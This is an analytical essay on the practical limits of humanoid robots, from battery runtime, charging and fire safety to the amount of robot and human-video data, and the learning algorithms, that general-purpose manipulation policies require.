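In a factory, the share of the day a robot can work matters more than how long it runs on one charge. The Robot Report put the battery life of Agility's earlier Digit robot at up to eight hours, depending on use, but the robot spent one hour charging for every two it worked. Digit 5 runs for only 90 minutes but then charges in nine minutes, so it should get more done in a day.

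Atlas can change its own battery in three minutes. A flat battery charges in an hour and a half, and a full one lasts two hours under heavy lifting, so one spare is enough to keep the robot working. The table shows how many robots are needed to staff one post around the clock. It leaves out the walk to the charger and assumes that Figure 03 charges at its full 2 kilowatts.

| Robot and method | Hours of work per day | Robots needed per post |
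|---|---|---|
| Earlier Digit, charging | 16 | 1.5 |
| Figure 03, charging | 19.5 | 1.23 |
| Digit 5, fast charging | 21.8 | 1.1 |
| Atlas, swapping under heavy lifting | 23.4 | 1.03 |

Short runtime therefore increases the number of robots needed by 3% to 50%, which adds expense but doesn't prevent their use. Agility wants Digit to work more than 20 hours a day, and some customers want one robot to cover three shifts, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). Agility still has to demonstrate such long workdays in customers' factories. At one factory in South Carolina, though, a Digit already brings parts to an industrial washer faster than the washer can clean them, so a longer-lasting battery wouldn't increase output there.

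Fast charging has its own drawbacks. Filling a battery in nine minutes takes nearly 7 kilowatts for each kilowatt-hour it holds. A Digit 5 working around the clock would charge more than 14 times a day, so a battery that lasted 2,000 charges would wear out in about four and a half months. If each replacement cost $1,000 (an invented figure), replacements would add 33 cents to the cost of each hour of work. Electricity would add less, at 10 cents an hour for a robot that draws 500 watts at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

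Wheels avoid much of the problem. A wheeled robot uses almost no power to stand still, and a 100 kg machine rolling over a hard floor at walking speed needs only about 20 watts to overcome rolling resistance. It can carry a heavy battery low down, where the weight makes it more stable. Newman notes that wheels make strength and endurance less of a challenge, but that wheeled robots can't climb stairs, step over clutter or angle themselves to reach into a cupboard. A robot that works at a bench can run on mains power, which removes the endurance limit, and a rail along the floor or ceiling can extend its reach.

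Legs and large batteries also raise safety problems. Cutting the power stops a wheeled robot, but it can make a legged one fall over. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that legged humanoids are less predictable and riskier near people than similar wheeled machines. Agility's humanoid, Digit 5, will stop or sit down when someone gets too close.

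Batteries can also catch fire. According to Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, some safety standards set the threshold for a large battery at 1 kWh, and batteries that large are usually confined to commercial and industrial settings. Figure 03 and Optimus both carry more than twice that. Taylor found no battery standard written specifically for humanoids, though Figure says it worked with a testing laboratory to adapt one. In Figure's tests, its battery survived one-metre drops onto concrete, and no flames escaped when engineers deliberately overheated a cell. Given the fire risk, a household robot may be better off with a small battery and frequent charging than with enough energy for a whole day.

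### Which jobs are out of reach?

Batteries rule out jobs that require a legged robot to work for many hours far from any power supply. A humanoid that walks at 3.6 km/h for four hours covers about 14 km, so it can go only 7 km from its charger and return, with no charge left for work. To search mountains for a lost hiker or spend a week planting trees, it would need a vehicle or a person to bring fresh batteries.

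Motors rule out a different set of jobs for current humanoids. Atlas can lift at most 50 kg, and only briefly. Most adults weigh more than that, so it could not lift most adult patients from the floor by itself. Digit 5 carries about 23 kg, and the H2 Plus's arms carry much less. A stronger humanoid is possible, but it would probably be heavier and more dangerous to be near. Much nursing and care work would require a robot that is strong, light and soft to the touch, which is the hardest combination to achieve.

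For most other work, these limits only raise costs. Factories, warehouses and homes can install chargers, and few household chores take more than an hour or two at a stretch. Lambert reported the problems that made Elon Musk delay Optimus, and batteries were not among them.

### How much could more thinking help?

The quickest gains would come from using less energy. AI researchers could train policies that straighten the robot's legs, swing its arms efficiently and avoid postures that overheat a joint. They could do most of this in simulation and check the results on existing robots within hours. They could also shrink the robot's models so its computers use less power. In the example above, halving the robot's consumption would let it work a full eight-hour shift on its original 10 kg battery.

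Motor design also suits computation, because engineers can calculate magnetic fields and heat flow accurately. A program can compare thousands of arrangements of copper, magnets and gears before anyone builds one. Inference Magazine asks whether AI could choose the best magnets for a robot's shoulder while balancing weight, durability and ease of manufacture. Simulation seems able to handle the magnetic part. Gear wear and variations in production are harder to predict, so designers would still need prototypes.

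Artificial muscles and new battery chemistries depend more on experiments, because small impurities and defects can determine whether a material lasts. Testing whether a cell survives 1,000 charges takes 83 days if each charge and discharge takes two hours in total. Laboratories can test many cells in parallel, and a model might predict a failure from the first few weeks, but the effects of ten years of ageing are harder to test quickly. Even Figure's work on containing battery fires, which used existing cells, took about a year of modelling, physical testing and redesign.

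## How much real-world data does a general-purpose robot need?

The best-known estimate comes from Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who moderated the 2025 debate. He wrote in August 2025 that large vision-language models learn from about 100,000 years of text and images, while the largest reported robot dataset held about one year of recordings.

The first figure is the time a person would need to read and view all the material. Goldberg takes the conversion from Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence, and a rough calculation gives a similar result. Large language models in 2024 learned from around 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or roughly 11.25 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute without stopping would need about 86,000 years to read them, and viewing the images would take more time.

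The second figure adds up hours of recorded teleoperation. Many robots worked in parallel, so collecting a year of data took less than a year. The 10,000 hours used to train Physical Intelligence's π0 come to 1.1 years. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 100,000-fold gap, and Goldberg concludes that at this pace a robot with as much data as ChatGPT would arrive in 100,000 years.

Goldberg's own article describes a much larger collection. Ambi Robotics, which Goldberg co-founded, recorded 22 years of robot data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. In *Igniting the Real Robot Revolution Requires Closing the “Data Gap”* (2025), a talk at MIT, he put the total at 200,000 hours. Counting this data would shrink the gap to a factor of about 4,500. Goldberg has a reason to leave it out, because the packages vary but the task and the surroundings hardly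 do, and a general-purpose robot needs variety in all three. He also has a stake in the argument, since the article recommends Ambi's method of collecting data from robots at work.

### The gap with newer datasets

Several companies have since reported far more than a year of data. The robotics company Generalist announced 270,000 hours in *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (2025) and said it was adding 10,000 hours a week. Five months later, it reported more than 500,000 hours for its next model, GEN-1. This is consistent with the stated pace, which would have brought the total to 490,000 hours after 22 weeks. According to Li (2026), in *Gen1.5模型带来重要进展*, the company has published no total for GEN-1.5, which was released in August 2026.

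In July 2026, Xiaomi reported over 100,000 hours of real-world recordings (cited in *Self-Distilling Future Video Representations for World Action Models*, 2026). A month later, Dyna Robotics announced that its DYNA-2 model had learned from more than a million hours of first-person video of people. Dyna describes this as 170 years of waking life, which is 114 years when counted at 24 hours a day, as in Goldberg's figures.

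| Dataset | Hours | Years | Times smaller than 100,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest robot dataset in Goldberg's estimate | About 8,800 | 1 | 100,000 |
| Xiaomi | 100,000 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Ambi Robotics | 193,000 | 22 | 4,500 |
| Generalist, GEN-0 | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 |
| Generalist, GEN-1 | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 |
| Dyna, DYNA-2 | 1,000,000 | 114 | 880 |

The biggest numbers in the table are for data collected without robots. Generalist pretrains its models on recordings from devices that people wear or hold while they work, and Dyna uses ordinary video. Goldberg's definition requires video together with a robot's motion commands, so neither would count. That may be why he still described a 100,000-year gap in a January 2026 interview, *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap*. Robot recordings remain scarce. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that all the public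 robot datasets combined contain only about 20,000 hours, even on a generous count, though Armen Aghajanyan's estimate for teleoperation data was more than twice that. DROID, one of the best-known datasets, took 50 people a year to collect and contains 350 hours.

Goldberg's waiting time also depends on how data collection grows. At a steady 10,000 hours a week, Generalist would need almost 1,700 years to reach the equivalent of 100,000 years of data. If its collection kept multiplying as it did between GEN-0 and GEN-1, it would need about five years. Two totals are too few to show whether growth is steady or exponential, so they don't support either forecast.

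### Is an hour of movement like an hour of reading?

The size of the gap depends largely on the unit. A person reads about 20,000 tokens an hour, while π0 sends a two-armed robot 2.5 million numbers an hour (50 commands a second, each with 14 numbers). If all of π0's 10,000 hours of data had that form, they would contain 25 billion numbers, and 15 trillion tokens would be only 600 times as many. That ratio is no better an estimate than Goldberg's, because each command is nearly the same as the one before it. But it shows that the figure of 100,000 comes partly from measuring both text and robot data in units of time.

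Some hours of movement data contain more actions than others. Ma and colleagues found about 45,000 separate action sequences in 100 hours of first-person human video but about 8,000 in 100 hours of robot data, because teleoperated arms move slowly and often stand idle.

A vision-language-action model also starts with much of what its parent model learned from text and images, so some of the 100,000 years counts as data the robot already has. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) reports that a policy for pouring water scored 0.90 out of 1 when its vision network had been pretrained on ordinary images. With the same recordings and an untrained network of the same size, it scored 0.03. The advantage may shrink as physical data becomes plentiful, since Li reports that Generalist trained about 99% of GEN-1's parameters from scratch.

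Finally, nobody has shown that a robot needs as much data as a chatbot. A chatbot's training covers law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which a robot doesn't need to know to load a dishwasher. A twenty-year-old has been awake for less than 120,000 hours, a quarter of Generalist's collection, although people may learn far more from each hour. A robot could also need more data than a chatbot, because it often can't undo its mistakes.

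### What a scaling law measures

A better way to estimate the requirement is to train the same policy on different amounts of data and measure how its errors fall. If the results follow a regular curve, researchers call it a scaling law. Generalist uses the form

L(D) = (D_c ÷ D)^α

where L is the error, D is the amount of data, and D_c and α are constants that researchers fit to the results. The exponent α determines what more data buys. Doubling the data multiplies the error by 2^−α, and cutting the error to 1/k of its value takes k^(1/α) times as much data. If α is 0.5, halving the error takes four times the data. If α is 0.1, it takes about a thousand times.

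For GEN-0, Generalist pretrained models on different fractions of its recordings and then trained each one further on 16 sets of tasks, from building with Lego to packing fast food. It measured how far each model's predicted next action was from what the person in the recording did. This error fell on all 16 sets as the pretraining data grew, and it followed a power law closely enough for the company to predict how well a model would handle clothes after pretraining on a billion recorded action sequences. A small model with one billion parameters stopped improving early, while models with six and seven billion kept improving with more data.

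The company also tested the trend on real robots, with evaluators who did not know which model they were watching. More pretraining raised success rates even when the models had only 5.6 hours of task recordings. But the best results, with success rates of up to 99% on some tasks, came from combining all of the pretraining data with more than 550 hours of task recordings. Generalist titled one part of its announcement "Robotics is No Longer Limited By Data", but these results don't fully support that claim, and the company sells the models it tested.

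### Places matter more than repetitions

GEN-0's curve is based on the total amount of data, while the 2024 study of imitation learning separated the number of places and objects from the number of demonstrations. Its team took a hand-held gripper to 32 places, with a different object in each, and recorded about 3,600 usable demonstrations for each of two tasks: pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and setting a computer mouse on its pad, facing forward. The team trained policies on 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the places and tested each one in eight new places with new objects. Human testers scored every step but did not choose which policy ran next. They watched more than 15,000 trials over the whole project.

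The gap between the policies' scores and a perfect score shrank roughly as a power of the number of places. Extra demonstrations in the same places helped up to about 50 per place (400 demonstrations for 8 places, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32), but added little after that. In another test, training on the first 800 of over 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places worked nearly as well as training on all of them.

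This weakens any estimate that counts only hours. A company could gain almost nothing from collecting eight times as much data, but a lot from spreading the same amount over more kitchens. Generalist similarly found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, and *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) found that diversity improves results independently of the number of hours.

### What would 99.9% cost?

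The mouse task shows what an exponent means in practice. The policy scored 0.933 after training in 32 places, and the team's fitted curve predicts a score of 0.99 after 1,191 places. The shortfall would drop from 0.067 to 0.01, a factor of 6.7, for 37 times as many places. That implies

α = ln(6.7) ÷ ln(37) ≈ 0.53

At this exponent, reducing the shortfall by another factor of ten requires about 80 times as many places. Four people collected recordings for two new tasks in one afternoon, covering 32 places per task. At that rate, one person would need about two afternoons to cover 32 places for one task.

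| Score in unfamiliar places | Places | Demonstrations | Afternoons for one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.933 | 32 | 1,600 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 1,191 | 60,000 | 74 |
| 0.999 | 95,000 | 4.7 million | 5,900 |

The last row is about 24 years of working afternoons for one task, putting a mouse on a pad. It also extends the curve 3,000 times beyond the range the team tested. The team fitted the curve to six points and assumed that enough data would remove all error. If the gripper sometimes slips for reasons that its cameras can't detect, no number of places will bring the score to 0.999. The policy learned each task separately, but GEN-0 improved on all 16 of its sets of tasks from the same pretraining, so a robot that does a thousand tasks should need much less than a thousand times this data.

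The calculation applies only to imitation learning. Performance would improve with data at a different rate if the robot could practise or if the method learned more from each place.

### Can video of people replace robot data?

Goldberg estimated that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, and much of it shows people using their hands. He did not expect software to recover precise finger and object movements from flat images in the foreseeable future, so he doubted that the video would help soon. However, experiments in 2026 suggest that a policy can learn a good deal from imprecise movement data if there is enough of it.

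*EgoScale* (Zheng, Niu et al., 2026) used 20,854 hours of video, mostly from cameras that people wore at home and at work. Software estimated the positions of the wrist and points along the fingers in each frame, then converted them into joint angles for a robot hand with 22 degrees of freedom. The team pretrained policies on 1,000 to 20,000 hours of video, then trained each on the same robot demonstrations, at most 100 per task. The five tasks included separating one card from a deck and moving liquid with a syringe. The average completion score, which gives credit for partial progress, rose from 0.30 with 1,000 hours of video to 0.71 with 20,000.

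The error in predicting human hand movements fell steadily too, along the line

L = 0.024 − 0.003 × ln(D)

with D in thousands of hours. (The paper gives D in hours, but the formula would then produce negative errors.) *Motus2* (2026) found the same kind of line over a similar range, using video from paired cameras. Such a line can't continue forever, since this one would reach zero error at about three million hours. A power law with an exponent of 0.16 passes through the same two end points and never reaches zero. To halve the error once more, the line calls for about 12 times as much video and the power law for more than 80 times. A curve can therefore fit well over the measured range and still leave the amount of data needed uncertain by a factor of seven.

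Ma and colleagues made the most direct comparison between human and robot data. They pretrained one model on 5,000 hours of human video and an identical one on 5,000 hours of robot recordings, then trained both on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations. The table gives each model's error in predicting robot movements. The figures without pretraining are calculated from the percentage gains the team reports.

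| Pretraining | Error on practised tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None on people or robots | About 0.010 | About 0.027 |
| 5,000 hours of robot data | 0.0071 | 0.0254 |
| 5,000 hours of human video | 0.0067 | 0.0204 |

Both kinds of data helped with practised tasks. On new tasks, human video cut the error by about a quarter, while robot data barely reduced it, and increasing the robot data from 100 to 5,000 hours did not help. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to variety, because the robot recordings came from a limited set of laboratories and scripted tasks. Robot data from thousands of homes might have done much better.

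The same team reports success in 90% of trials with unfamiliar objects, compared with none for a baseline model. The baseline had no pretraining on human or robot data, so the result shows that human video is useful but doesn't show that it beats robot data on a real machine. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) supports the same conclusion with a better-controlled experiment, which increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data, the amount of training and the task demonstrations fixed. Success on four real tasks rose with each increase.

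Lower prediction error doesn't always make a robot more successful. Zheng and colleagues found that the two were closely correlated, but the 2024 study found that they often were not, which is why it relied on human testers. Some error is also unavoidable. If people pick up a cup by the handle half the time and by the rim the other half, even a perfect policy can't predict which they will choose.

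### What a million hours bought

Dyna trained its model on up to a million hours of human video, fifty times the most that Zheng and colleagues used. In *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, topicqueue reports the model's average scores on 14 tasks after further training on robot data: 20% with 1,000 hours of human video, 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. Each tenfold increase added 11 points on average. If that continued, with the same robot data for each task, reaching 90% would take about 2.3 billion hours of video, more than twice Goldberg's 100,000 years.

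Individual tasks improved less smoothly than the average. The robot never managed to turn the key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours of data, but scored 90% with a million hours. An average over 14 tasks can hide several such jumps, and nobody knows how much data the next ones will take.

A company wouldn't usually rely on human video alone to reach a 90% success rate either. Generalist used about one hour of robot data per task with GEN-1, which averaged a 99% success rate on a group of simple tasks, including folding boxes and packing phones. GEN-0 averaged 64%, and a model without pretraining averaged 19%. Generalist also changed its training methods and added reinforcement learning for GEN-1, so the extra 230,000 hours of data explain only part of the gain. The company says other tasks it tried did not reach 99%.

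### How much robot data is left to collect?

These results suggest that cheap human recordings can reduce the amount of robot data each task needs. Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports a 59% average success rate on ten short tasks after a single demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds. Five minutes of demonstrations per task raised it to 83%. Nvidia's Jim Fan, quoted by Li, cautions that the result depends on how close the new tasks are to the pretraining data, since a model that has seen thousands of zips needs little help with another one.

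Most successful training methods still include some robot data. Zheng and colleagues supplemented a large video collection with 50 hours of recordings of people and four hours of recordings of robots doing similar tasks at matching tables. Their robot could then learn to fold a shirt from one robot demonstration and 100 human ones, with a score of 0.88. It failed when either the large video collection or the four hours of robot data was left out. Physical Intelligence found that its π0.5 model, already pretrained on robot data, could learn to handle situations that appeared only in human recordings, without a special transfer method.

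The video in *EgoScale* covers 6,015 tasks. If a robot needed one hour of robot data for each, as with GEN-1, it would need roughly 6,000 hours in total, less than π0 used in 2024. This estimate is probably too low for a general-purpose robot. GEN-1 showed its reliability by repeating one task hundreds of times at a workstation, and the 2024 study suggests that a robot needs recordings from a great many places to be reliable in unfamiliar ones. Human video can supply much of that variety, since people already work in all those places.

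Video still leaves out force, as Brooks complained. The error curve Zheng and colleagues measured doesn't reflect this omission, because it tracks only wrist and finger movement.

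## Could better learning algorithms make up for missing data?

The strongest case that algorithms limit robotics rests on how little practice people need to learn a physical skill. Most people learn to drive in a few dozen hours and can use an unfamiliar tool within an afternoon. Evolution cannot have prepared anyone to drive, since cars are too recent. A learning method far more efficient than today's must therefore be possible, and researchers might find it without recording more robot data. In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, Yann LeCun blames the lack of household robots on present AI methods and points out that machines cannot yet do what a 10-year-old can.

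The usual reply is that learner drivers have already had years of practice at other things. By the age of 17, a person has been awake for about 100,000 hours, many of them spent judging distances, riding bicycles and watching other people drive. Fifty hours of driving practice add 0.05% to that. The lessons resemble the last stage of training a robot, when a policy that has already learned from a large dataset is trained on a few recordings of a new task. Generalist's GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task at that stage. Its tasks were much easier than driving, but learning quickly at the last stage doesn't prove that the whole process was efficient.

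Evolution may have supplied part of the skill as well. A foal can walk within hours of birth, so genes can evidently encode some control of movement, although Erdil argued that the genome is too small to specify the brain's connections. The policies that make four-legged robots walk often have fewer than a million parameters (adjustable numbers), which would fit into a genome many times over. Skilled use of the hands seems to depend more on learning, since babies take months to grasp things reliably and children take years to learn to tie their shoelaces.

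The largest datasets for training robots contain more hours of experience than a child has. But a child also chooses what to try, feels the result and tries again, and video of other people provides none of this. Children's advantage over robots could therefore come from a better algorithm or from better data. To find out which matters more, researchers have to change the training method while keeping the data the same.

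### How a vision-language-action model works

Ai and colleagues built π0.7 around Gemma 3, a Google model already trained on images and text. This "backbone", which has about 4 billion parameters, processes the instruction and the images from up to four cameras, including up to six earlier frames from each, taken one second apart. A smaller network with 860 million parameters, the action expert, takes the backbone's internal activity as input and produces 50 movements at a time.

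The action expert learns by flow matching, as in π0, but its errors don't change the backbone. The backbone instead learns to predict a compressed version of each movement as a string of symbols, much as a language model predicts words. This setup makes training more stable, and Physical Intelligence says it helps the backbone keep what it learned from the internet.

Slower models guide this fast controller. One breaks a request like "clean the kitchen" into steps like "open the fridge door". Another generates images of what the cameras should see when the step is complete. These images can show details that words leave out, such as where to grip the handle.

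| Part of π0.7 | Output | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| High-level policy | The next step, in words | A new instruction for each step |
| Image generator, 14 billion parameters | Pictures of the step's result | 1.25 seconds to make, at least every 4 seconds |
| Backbone and action expert | 50 movements | 38 to 127 milliseconds to compute, every 15 or 25 movements |
| Motor controller | Current to each motor | Continuous |

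The parts run at the same time, and the fast controller always uses the latest available step and pictures. Because the robot keeps moving while the network computes, the team simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, so the policy learned to continue smoothly from movements already under way.

In *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, Chris Paxton sees this divided structure as a strength because the parts can learn from very different sources. He expects data to solve robotics, but accepts that companies will still need algorithms to find, generate and select the right data.

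### The case for world models

Critics think a model trained on pictures and text is the wrong starting point. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, relays the objection that such a model has learned the names of objects but can learn physics only from robot actions. *ZimaBlue* (2026) similarly argues that the design leaves too much to be learned from a limited supply of robot demonstrations. If the critics are right, a different design could need fewer demonstrations.

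LeCun's alternative is a world model, which predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action, according to an account of his lecture by Brown University (2026). A robot can use such a model to plan. It considers many possible sequences of movements, predicts where each would lead, and picks the sequence a that minimises

distance(P(s, a), g)

where s is the current state, P is the world model's prediction and g is the goal, which can be a photograph of the finished task. The robot makes the first movement, looks again and repeats the search. LeCun wants the predictions to be abstract, so that the model doesn't waste effort on details that nobody could predict, such as the exact folds of a curtain. A vision-language-action model normally goes straight from images to movements without comparing possible results.

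The best evidence for this approach is V-JEPA 2, a model from Meta, where LeCun was chief AI scientist. Its abstract, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, reports that after further training on less than 62 hours of robot video, the model could plan how to pick up and place objects with robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no data. By comparison, π0 was trained on 10,000 hours of robot data. But V-JEPA 2 had first learned from more than a million hours of internet video, and picking up and placing objects is much easier than folding laundry. The result shows that a method can replace robot data with another kind of data, but not that it can learn as much from less data overall.

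Many laboratories have chosen a compromise, the world-action model. NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* defines it as a policy that starts from a video or world model and learns both to predict how the scene will change and to produce movements. The idea is that a model trained to generate video has already learned something about how objects fall, slide and bend.

The evidence that world-action models work better is mixed so far. *Faster-WAM* (2026) lists scores on a simulated test that changes the lighting, camera position and other conditions. π0.5, a vision-language-action model, succeeded in 85.7% of trials, while LingBot-VA, a world-action model, succeeded in 69.5%. π0, an older vision-language-action model, succeeded in only 53.6%, so two models of the same type can differ more than two models of different types. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that world-action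 models often made more progress with the right object and disturbed other objects less, but it describes this evidence as associative, not causal.

A more informative experiment in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) added a world model to an existing policy. The policy proposed eight possible movements, and the world model chose the one with the best predicted result. The success rate across sixteen tasks rose from 65% to 77%. An untrained predictor in the same role did worse than the policy alone, so the gain came from what the world model had learned. On seven tasks with room for improvement, the world model achieved 82% of the gain that a perfect simulator would have given.

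With new objects or new kinds of movement, though, the success rate stayed close to zero. The planner could only choose among the eight movements it received, and in these cases all of them were bad. Better planning helped the robot use skills the policy already had, but it didn't add missing ones.

### Practice on a real robot

An algorithm can also let a robot produce its own data. In 2025 Physical Intelligence tested a form of reinforcement learning called RECAP, which *π\*0.6* describes. The robot attempts a task, and a person records whether it succeeded. An expert may take over to correct a mistake. A separate network then learns to estimate how many more time steps the robot will need to finish, and the team uses these estimates to judge each movement:

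advantage = T_before − (n + T_after)

Here T_before and T_after are the estimates before and after a stretch of n steps. Suppose the network estimates that the robot needs 400 more steps, and 50 steps later it estimates 330. The advantage is 400 − (50 + 330) = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of the first estimate. If the robot instead dropped the shirt and the estimate rose to 500, the advantage would be −150.

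Movements with a high enough advantage are labeled "positive" and the rest "negative". The policy trains on all the movements and their labels, and engineers ask it for "positive" movements when it runs. This way, it can learn from failed attempts without copying them.

The baseline was a policy with the same pretraining and demonstrations but no practice. Throughput is the number of successes per hour, so it increases with both speed and reliability.

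| Task | Time limit | Change in throughput after practice |
|---|---|---|
| Fold a T-shirt or shorts from a basket | 200 s | Up by half |
| Fold a button-up shirt from a basket | 500 s | More than doubled |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | More than doubled |
| Build, label and stack a cardboard box | 600 s | Doubled |

Practice also roughly halved the failure rate on the shirt and espresso tasks, and the final policies succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task except the button-up shirt. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. In another test, the policy learned to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, a step it had often got wrong. It succeeded 97% of the time after training without any new demonstrations or corrections.

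These gains come from both a new method and new data. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, which took at most about 33 hours of robot time in total. The box task took 960 attempts per round, or up to 320 hours in total. Its throughput fell after the first round before it rose. People also had to judge the attempts and reset the scene.

One comparison did keep the data the same. The team used two established methods to train policies on everything the robots had recorded for the T-shirt task. Advantage-weighted regression gives more weight to better movements and largely discards the bad ones. It succeeded fairly often, but the robot was slow. The other method, a version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the policy in small steps towards actions that earned a higher score. It is hard to use with flow matching and did not perform well. RECAP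 had by far the highest throughput of the three, even though the other two could learn from attempts by robots that RECAP had already improved. This is good evidence that the algorithm matters, but it covers one task, and the company was comparing its own method with its own implementations of the other two.

### Can a robot combine skills it already has?

A policy that could combine known skills in new ways would not need recordings of every task. Ai and colleagues tried to make π0.7 do this by labelling each training recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot runs, engineers ask for a fast, mistake-free attempt of the highest quality. The labels let the team also train on failures and clumsy attempts, including recordings made by earlier policies.

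To test the labels, the team sorted its laundry recordings by quality and speed. It then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without labels. Performance kept improving as the team added worse recordings with labels, but could decline when it added them without labels.

This experiment comes closest of all the company's experiments to separating the effect of the algorithm from that of the data. The movements in each pair of training sets were identical, yet the method determined whether more data helped or hurt. The labels contain extra information, and people had to supply the quality scores, but scoring a recording takes far less work than making one.

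Another test shows how much π0.7 still depends on its data. The team trained one model without a random 20% of the robot data and another without the 20% that had the greatest variety of tasks. The second model did much worse on tasks it had not practised, although both had the same amount of data. The better algorithm made varied data more useful but did not remove the need for it.

π0.7 could do some short tasks for which the company had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press and wiping headphones with a cloth. It often succeeded more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% of the time on unfamiliar tasks or familiar ones with an unfamiliar robot. In the shirt-folding test with unfamiliar industrial arms, it succeeded in 80% of trials, against 80.6% for the ten expert operators. It also gripped the cloth from directly above instead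 of at an angle, which suited the larger arms better and was not how people had done it in the recordings.

Loading a sweet potato into an air fryer was harder. The robot had to open the air fryer, put the potato in and close it. When told only to load the potato, π0.7 did part of the task after a few false starts but did not finish, which The Decoder describes only as a failure. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The team then trained the high-level policy on those spoken instructions, with no new teleoperation, and the robot could do the task by itself about as well as with a coach. In effect, π0.7 already had most of the movements, and a person supplied the plan.

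It is hard to tell how new the task was. After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two of their own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some related recordings in the public dataset DROID. They argue that recombining fragments like these is what generalisation means. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends on a very large dataset containing the right fragments.

Sergey Levine, a co-founder of the company, goes further, saying in an article republished by BusinessGhana that once a model can remix its skills, its abilities grow "more than linearly with the amount of data". The paper does not test this, because it varied the amount of data only for familiar laundry tasks. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began to offer its latest models to other robot developers, and in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) it tells them to upload data and train the models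 further for their own uses. Its best models evidently still need some data for most new jobs.

### General-purpose models as robot controllers

GPT-6 Astra offers a more extreme test, because it can control a robot without separate training for robotics. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 2,000 trials of the model. It receives camera images and the position of the arm, then chooses how far to move and turn the gripper. A conventional controller carries out the movement and sends back new images.

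| Test | Success |
|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0, simulated two-armed tasks | 76.0% |
| RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark | 26.9% |
| LIBERO-GeoMotion, simulated tasks needing precise angles and turns | 11.1% |
| Real robot | 40% |

On the real robot, Astra could reliably pick things up and put them down, but it failed every trial of some tasks that required precise alignment. LIBERO-GeoMotion is designed to combine easy instructions with difficult movements. Astra's low score on it suggests that the model can often identify where an object should go but can't work out a movement that gets it there. Astra also had an advantage in simulation because it could query whether the task was complete and continue if it wasn't, whereas a robot in a kitchen would have to determine that itself.

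Even so, 40% is a lot for a model with no robot policy training, unless OpenAI included robot recordings in its original training data. Astra could also learn simple strategies from demonstrations in its instructions and use touch readings to correct its movements. General knowledge can therefore replace some robot data, especially for deciding what to do.

Delay is a separate problem. A glass that slides off an 80-centimetre table hits the floor in 0.4 seconds. π0.7 can compute a new chunk in that time, but Astra pauses for seconds between movements. Such pauses matter little when the robot is moving blocks that stay put, but they are a serious problem when it is pouring, catching or holding something slippery.

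A slow general model can plan while a fast policy moves the arm, as π0.7's layers do. Zhou and colleagues describe systems in which a language model can call a trained robot policy for tasks that involve contact. Using a planner reduces the number of tasks that need recordings, but the fast policy still has to learn its skills from robot data.

A slow model might also help train a fast one. π0.7 learned from recordings made by earlier policies and matched the specialised ones that had practised with RECAP. A general model could similarly attempt tasks slowly, and engineers could train a small, quick network on its successes. This would save operators' time, although each attempt would still need a real robot or a good simulator.

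### What would separate algorithm from data?

Most published comparisons change several things at once. *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?* (2026) acknowledges that its models differ from π0.5 in size, vision network, method of producing movements and robot pretraining. It also finds that the best design depends on the length of the task, the number of demonstrations and how much the scene changes, so the best method in one comparison may not be the best in another.

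*VLANeXt Family* (2026) replaces a vision-language backbone with a video one and keeps the rest of its training framework the same. This is a much fairer test than comparing two companies' finished models, but the two backbones were pretrained on different data. If the video version did better, the cause could be its design or its pretraining data. To find out which, researchers would have to pretrain both designs on the same video, images and text, which would be far more expensive.

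The effect of removing data is easier to test than the effect of a better algorithm. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, compared with 9% for a model trained without the company's recordings of human behaviour. If nothing else differed, that is a larger effect than any change of method described here. But it shows only that Figure's current method needs those recordings, and a more efficient method might have needed a tenth of them.

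A decisive experiment would vary both the algorithm and the amount of data. Researchers would train an old and a new method on, say, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 hours of the same recordings, with the same backbone and the same amount of computing. They would choose some tasks in advance and remove all related data from the recordings, to avoid the uncertainty over the air fryer. Evaluators who didn't know which policy was running would test all six policies on real robots.

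The result would show how much additional data a better algorithm could replace. A better algorithm is more valuable when adding data does less to improve the robot. By the scaling-law formula, a method that halves the error is worth about 3.7 times as many training places at the computer-mouse task's exponent of 0.53, and 32 times as many at an exponent of 0.2.

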